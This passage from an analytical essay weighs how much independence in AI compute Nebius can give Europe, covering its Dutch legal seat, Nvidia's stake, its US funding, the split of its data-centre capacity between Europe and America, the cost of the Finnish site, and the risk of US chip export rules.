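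Nebius makes use of this political interest. In a June 2026 release on Britain, carried by Deutsche Börse, it said its planned 65 MW of deployments there fitted the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan. Nebius has also faced political questions from customers. Boroditsky told Fierce Network in *Neocloud newbie Nebius isn’t worried about AI bubble bursting* that the history of Nebius and Volozh had come up as a concern in the company's early days.

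In September 2025, the list of risks at the foot of the Microsoft announcement included "market conditions". In the Meta announcement of March 2026, this became "market, macroeconomic and geopolitical conditions". Such lists are routine, and the new wording does not show that Volozh has changed his views. But his forecast for driverless cars assumed that a government would shut out suppliers because of where they came from, and a government could treat a supplier of compute the same way.

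## How much independence Nebius can give Europe

A European company that rents GPUs from Nebius depends on a Dutch supplier and on everyone that supplier depends on. How much independence this gives Europe varies across Nebius's seat and governing law, shareholders and stock exchange, sites and electricity, server design, chips, cloud software and customers. Nebius is clearly European in a few of these areas and relies heavily on the United States in the others.

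### Dutch law and American money

Nebius Group is a Dutch public company, so it answers to Dutch courts and EU law. It has no American parent that Washington could order to cut off a European customer, whereas Amazon and Microsoft, which rent out the same chips in Frankfurt, are American companies.

Nebius is still subject to American law. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, US authorities can demand data from cloud companies subject to American jurisdiction, even if the servers are in Europe. Nebius runs data centres in the United States and trades on Nasdaq, so it would struggle to argue that it falls outside that jurisdiction. Customers can protect stored data better by keeping their own encryption keys than by relying on Nebius being based in the Netherlands.

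Nvidia's 9.3% stake in Nebius, which became public in July 2026, consisted of 22.26 million shares worth more than $4 billion at the time. The Moscow Times linked it to a partnership of March 2026, when Nvidia said it would invest $2 billion in Nebius. Nvidia disclosed the holding on the American regulatory form for investors who do not seek control, and 9.3% would not give it control anyway. The stake gives Nvidia a reason to keep supplying Nebius, but it also makes Nebius unlikely to lead any European move away from Nvidia's chips.

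Nebius raises much of its money in America too. In the second quarter of 2026 it sold 12.7 million new shares for about $2.8 billion, according to The Energy Mag (2026), and in October it borrowed $3.5 billion from Citi for 364 days, according to Baxtel's *Nebius*. ServerNews reported that it plans capital spending of $40–45 billion in 2027 and expects to cover 75–85% of that with customers' advance payments, loans secured on contracts and its own cash. That leaves roughly $6–11 billion to raise elsewhere. If Nasdaq suspended trading in Nebius, as it did with Yandex in 2022, the company would soon struggle to fund its building programme, in Finland as well as in Missouri.

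### Where the data centres are

Nebius often describes its size in contracted power, the electricity it has secured for data centres whether or not it has built them. By November 2026 it had 4 GW under contract and was aiming for 5 GW by the end of the year.

Company releases give the capacity of most of the large sites in megawatts. Nebius listed its Finnish and French sites in March 2026, and Baxtel's *Data Center News* places the French one in a former Bridgestone tyre factory in Béthune, near Lille. In May, Nebius broke ground in Independence, Missouri (Nebius, 2026), and a day later it announced a site of the same size in Pennsylvania (Nebius, 2026). The British figure comes from a June release (Nebius, 2026).

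| Site | Megawatts at full size | State of the project |
|---|---|---|
| Mäntsälä, Finland | 75 | Running; expansion finished in early 2026 |
| Lappeenranta, Finland | 310 | First capacity due in 2027 |
| Béthune, France | 240 | To open in phases |
| United Kingdom, several sites | 65 | First cluster running since November 2025; full size due in 2027 |
| Independence, Missouri | 1,200 | Construction began in May 2026 |
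| Pennsylvania | up to 1,200 | Land and power secured |
| Vineland, New Jersey | about 328 | Partly delivered; later phases due in the first half of 2027 |

The European sites come to 690 MW and the American ones to 2,728 MW, so Europe has about 20% of the total. The EU's share is about 18%, because it excludes the sites in Britain.

The Vineland figure is the least certain. Nebius announced 328 MW of fuel cells from Bloom Energy for its first American deployment, and managers later told investors that Vineland had switched to Bloom, so those fuel cells are probably for Vineland. But fuel cells can have more capacity than the servers use. Without Vineland, Europe's share rises to 22%.

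The table also leaves out sites for which Nebius has given no megawatt figure, such as Birmingham, Alabama, and space it leases in Iceland and elsewhere. The seven entries account for about 3.4 GW of the 4 GW under contract. If all the rest were in Europe, the European share would be 32%, but it is probably much lower, because in March Nebius had just over 750 MW in all of Europe, the Middle East and Africa, including leased space.

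In June 2026 Chernin estimated that 70–75% of the new capacity Nebius was building in the medium term was in the United States, according to The Transcript Desk. In the table, the American share is 82% without Mäntsälä, which is already finished. The figures may differ because neither of the two largest American campuses will reach full size soon. Independence, which Volozh called "our first project of this scale, but not the last," might not do so until 2029, 24/7 Wall St. reported in *Nebius Group Just Became a Major AI Infrastructure Player* (2026).

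On either figure, Nebius has moved a long way from its July 2024 plan to build new sites primarily in Europe. But it now plans several times as much capacity there as Mäntsälä provides. A French start-up that needs compute nearby cares about the capacity in Béthune, however much more there is in Missouri.

Most of this capacity does not exist yet. Andrey Korolenko, the chief product and infrastructure officer, told investors in August 2026 that Nebius still expected to have between 800 MW and 1 GW connected by the end of the year. He said connected power does not bring in revenue immediately, because engineers must first test the building, wire up the chips and install the platform. He expected the capacity to come into use during the first half of 2027, according to Zhitong Finance's *Nebius (NBIS.US) Q2 Conference Call* (2026). Mäntsälä, the only completed large European site in the table,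 would make up less than a tenth of that connected power.

Sterling and Raitano (2025) reported for Reuters in December 2025 that the United States was Nebius's top market by both revenue and installed capacity, even before the two giant campuses. They also cited an estimate by the property firm CBRE that capacity sold to neoclouds in Europe had risen 211%, to 414 MW, in the first nine months of 2025. That figure covers what all such companies took from data centre operators, not what Nebius sold to Europeans. Nebius's plans are large by European standards, since Lappeenranta alone would equal three-quarters of that capacity.

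Nebius has grown quickly since then. Its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $1.96 billion, up from $302 million a year earlier, according to Telecompaper's *Nebius revenue jumps 571 percent to USD 981 million in Q3* (2026). Four more sites began to earn revenue in the third quarter. But Nebius postponed some leased capacity to 2027, including the later phases in New Jersey, and now expects 2026 revenue to be at the bottom of its $3.0–3.4 billion forecast.

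### What a Finnish data centre buys from America

The Lappeenranta data centre is a good test of how European a data centre located in Europe is. Its land, building and electricity supply are in Finland, under Finnish law. Reuters put the cost at $10 billion, or about $32 million per megawatt. That is far more than a building with power and cooling normally costs, so the figure presumably includes the chips.

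Volozh's own breakdown of costs, from November 2025, allows a rough estimate of where the money would go:

- Land and electricity supply, at 1%, would cost about $100 million.
- The building and its electrical and cooling equipment, at 18–20%, would cost $1.8–2 billion.
- The GPUs, at 80%, would cost about $8 billion.

So Europe would have the parts of the site that account for a fifth of the cost, and most of the money would go to a layer that an American company controls. The purchase would also have to be repeated. Nebius spreads the cost of its computing equipment over five years in its accounts. If it replaced Lappeenranta's chips at that pace and at the same price, keeping the site up to date would cost about $1.6 billion a year.

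Because Nebius designs its own servers, it does not have to buy complete ones from American companies such as Dell or Supermicro. But the design has to fit whatever Nvidia makes, and Asian factories do most of the assembly.

Nebius has more control over its cloud software, which Volozh told investors in August 2026 can also run in other companies' data centres. But it runs on top of Nvidia's drivers and CUDA, the programming system that most AI developers use on Nvidia's chips. Nebius could rewrite its platform for another maker's chips, but customers would also have to adapt some of their software.

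When the podcast host asked Chernin how he dealt with Nvidia's power over Nebius, he said the best way to earn Nvidia's respect was for its engineers to respect yours, and that Nebius concentrated on what it could control. That is sensible advice for a supplier that wants early access to new chips, but it offers no protection if a government blocks their sale.

### The case for a European champion

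The newsletter Interconnected argued in October 2025 that Nebius was Europe's "best hope", shortly after the EU published a strategy for getting more companies to use AI. Its author disclosed running an investment fund in which Nebius is an important holding, and called government contracts a pleasant extra, not the reason for the investment.

Volozh defines sovereignty as control of the whole stack of hardware and software. He argues that Nebius comes closer to it than almost any other European company because it designs its own servers. He concedes that Nebius still needs Nvidia's GPUs and Asian assembly, but says Europe has to start with what it has.

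The second, more original part of the argument is that Europe should rely on companies that can win business outside Europe. The author criticises others for "sovereign regulatory capture", meaning that they win contracts because of where they are registered rather than the quality of their products. Examples include the French cloud company OVH and the German AI developer Aleph Alpha, and the author sees Mistral heading the same way. Nebius, by contrast, had just won Microsoft as a customer.

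This is a good argument about competence. A supplier that has satisfied Microsoft's engineers is less likely to fail a European hospital or bank than one that has sold only to its own government. Foreign sales also help Nebius buy chips in bulk and pay for software that European customers use.

Nebius's sales prove its ability, but they are a weaker argument that it can give Europe control, because they also tie the company to American customers. S&P Global (2026) put its long-term agreements at more than $45 billion in June 2026, roughly the combined value of the Microsoft and Meta contracts. None of the four billion-dollar cloud deals that followed was with a European customer. Volozh named two of the buyers, the American AI developer Reflection and the Canadian AI developer Cohere, and described the others as a new American laboratory and a trading company based in the United States.

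Nebius's European customers include Mistral and Black Forest Labs, which were among its first, and Revolut, which uses it heavily. Chernin told Sterling and Raitano that he expected growth in 2026 from companies such as the Dutch technology investor Prosus. Beyond 2027, he hoped to supply mainstream industrial companies such as Siemens and BMW. He argued that serving such companies would do more for European sovereignty than attracting large data centres owned by American firms.

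Chernin is probably right about that, if it happens. If Nebius earned a large part of its revenue from German manufacturers, it would have a commercial reason to protect European supply in a shortage. At present, its largest contractual obligations are to Microsoft and Meta.

### If Washington restricted chips or services

US export rules cover advanced chips made abroad with American technology, including those that Taiwan's TSMC makes for Nvidia. The US government can therefore require a Dutch buyer to have a licence.

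Washington came close to using this power on a large scale. In January 2025 the Biden administration published a rule that would have capped exports of advanced AI chips to most of the world. It exempted 18 allies, including the Netherlands, Finland, France and Britain, but not Iceland or Israel, where Nebius also has capacity. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May, before companies had to comply. Nebius's main European sites would have escaped the caps because Washington trusted their host countries, but a future rule might not exempt the same countries.

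If the US stopped selling chips for use in Europe, the GPUs at Mäntsälä would keep working, and Nebius's engineers could keep its own platform running. But the company could not fill Lappeenranta or Béthune with GPUs, and it would gradually run short of spare parts. If Nvidia also had to stop providing software updates and support, security holes would go unrepaired and new AI models would run badly or not at all. European customers would have some years to find an alternative, while American and Chinese competitors moved to newer chips.

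Being based in the Netherlands would help Nebius in some disputes, because the Dutch government could defend it in Brussels and Washington. The government has shown that it will intervene in a technology business. In autumn 2025 it took control of important decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in Nijmegen. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, and European carmakers warned that they might have to stop production. The Netherlands had control of the company but not its supplies, and it would be in a similar position with Nebius, which relies on Nvidia's chips. Its best lever would be ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines used to print the most advanced chips.

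Nebius has some protection from US chip restrictions because American companies need it. If it were cut off, Nvidia would lose a customer and part of the value of its shares in Nebius, and Microsoft and Meta are waiting for capacity. This protects the company better than it protects Europe. Washington could limit the chips Nebius buys for Finland without limiting those for Missouri. Most of Nebius's planned capacity is in the United States, so it could send the chips there and keep operating.

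Nvidia has encouraged Nebius on both sides of the Atlantic. At the groundbreaking in Missouri in May 2026, Nvidia vice president Ned Finkle said the AI buildout "must be rooted here in the United States". Less than a month later, another Nvidia vice president, Paolo Guglielmini, praised Nebius for letting British companies use AI "close to their data, customers and teams". Each was speaking to a local audience, but if chips were short and the US government had a preference about who got them, Nvidia would find it hard to refuse.

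Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, warned in Euronews that Europe was becoming "a digital colony between two AI empires". Nebius could help Europe much more if the US restricted access to AI models but not chips. If OpenAI had to withdraw its service, a bank that relied on it would lose access immediately, but a bank running an open model on Nebius's machines could keep using that model, because Nebius already has a copy that the developer can't take back.

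However, most of the open models come from outside Europe. In August 2026, Chernin named five models for investors that Nebius had added over the previous four weeks, one from Nvidia and four from Chinese developers, including Kimi K3 and a new version of DeepSeek. European customers could keep the versions they had but would depend on American or Chinese developers for better ones.

### Nebius and sovereign AI projects

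Nebius does not appear to hold a contract under any of the EU's sovereign AI programmes. The most ambitious is the AI gigafactories programme, for very large European data centres. Baxtel reported in October 2026 that a French consortium called Aether Infrastructure had chosen a former gearbox factory in Strasbourg for one of two planned sites, and did not name Nebius as a member. A year earlier, Interconnected complained that the EuroStack report, a well-known plan for a European technology industry, did not mention Nebius. Interconnected's author suspected that each government wanted a share for its own country's companies, which leaves little room for a Dutch company with Russian origins.

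The British government's link to Nebius is indirect. The UK Sovereign AI Fund supports companies that rent compute from Nebius, but the government itself is not a customer.

Nebius has come closer to national projects outside Europe. In 2025 Israel's innovation authority chose it to build a national supercomputer, with a state grant. In October 2026 it signed a preliminary agreement with Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-owned AI company, and the developer DataVolt, under which Nebius would be the tenant for up to 50 MW in the kingdom.

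Nebius may yet gain a role in European projects through a business model it launched in July 2026. In *Nebius introduces business model to scale AI cloud globally through infrastructure partnerships* (2026), it offered its designs, software and customers to other data centre owners, including "national AI projects". The partner pays for, builds and operates the site, and Nebius runs its cloud there. Volozh said in August that dozens of potential partners had contacted Nebius, but that the model was at a very early stage.

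For a European government, this could be a better route to independence than waiting for Nebius to build. The state or a local company would own the building and the chips, so Nebius could not move the chips to Missouri, and the government could reserve the compute for its own universities and hospitals. It would still have to buy the chips from Nvidia, and it would need the right to keep using the software if Nebius left or changed hands.

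Nebius's best-documented European programme so far is commercial. *Nebius brings compute pricing into the open* (2026) announced the extension of the company's AI Builder Program to Europe in October 2026. Nvidia was its partner.
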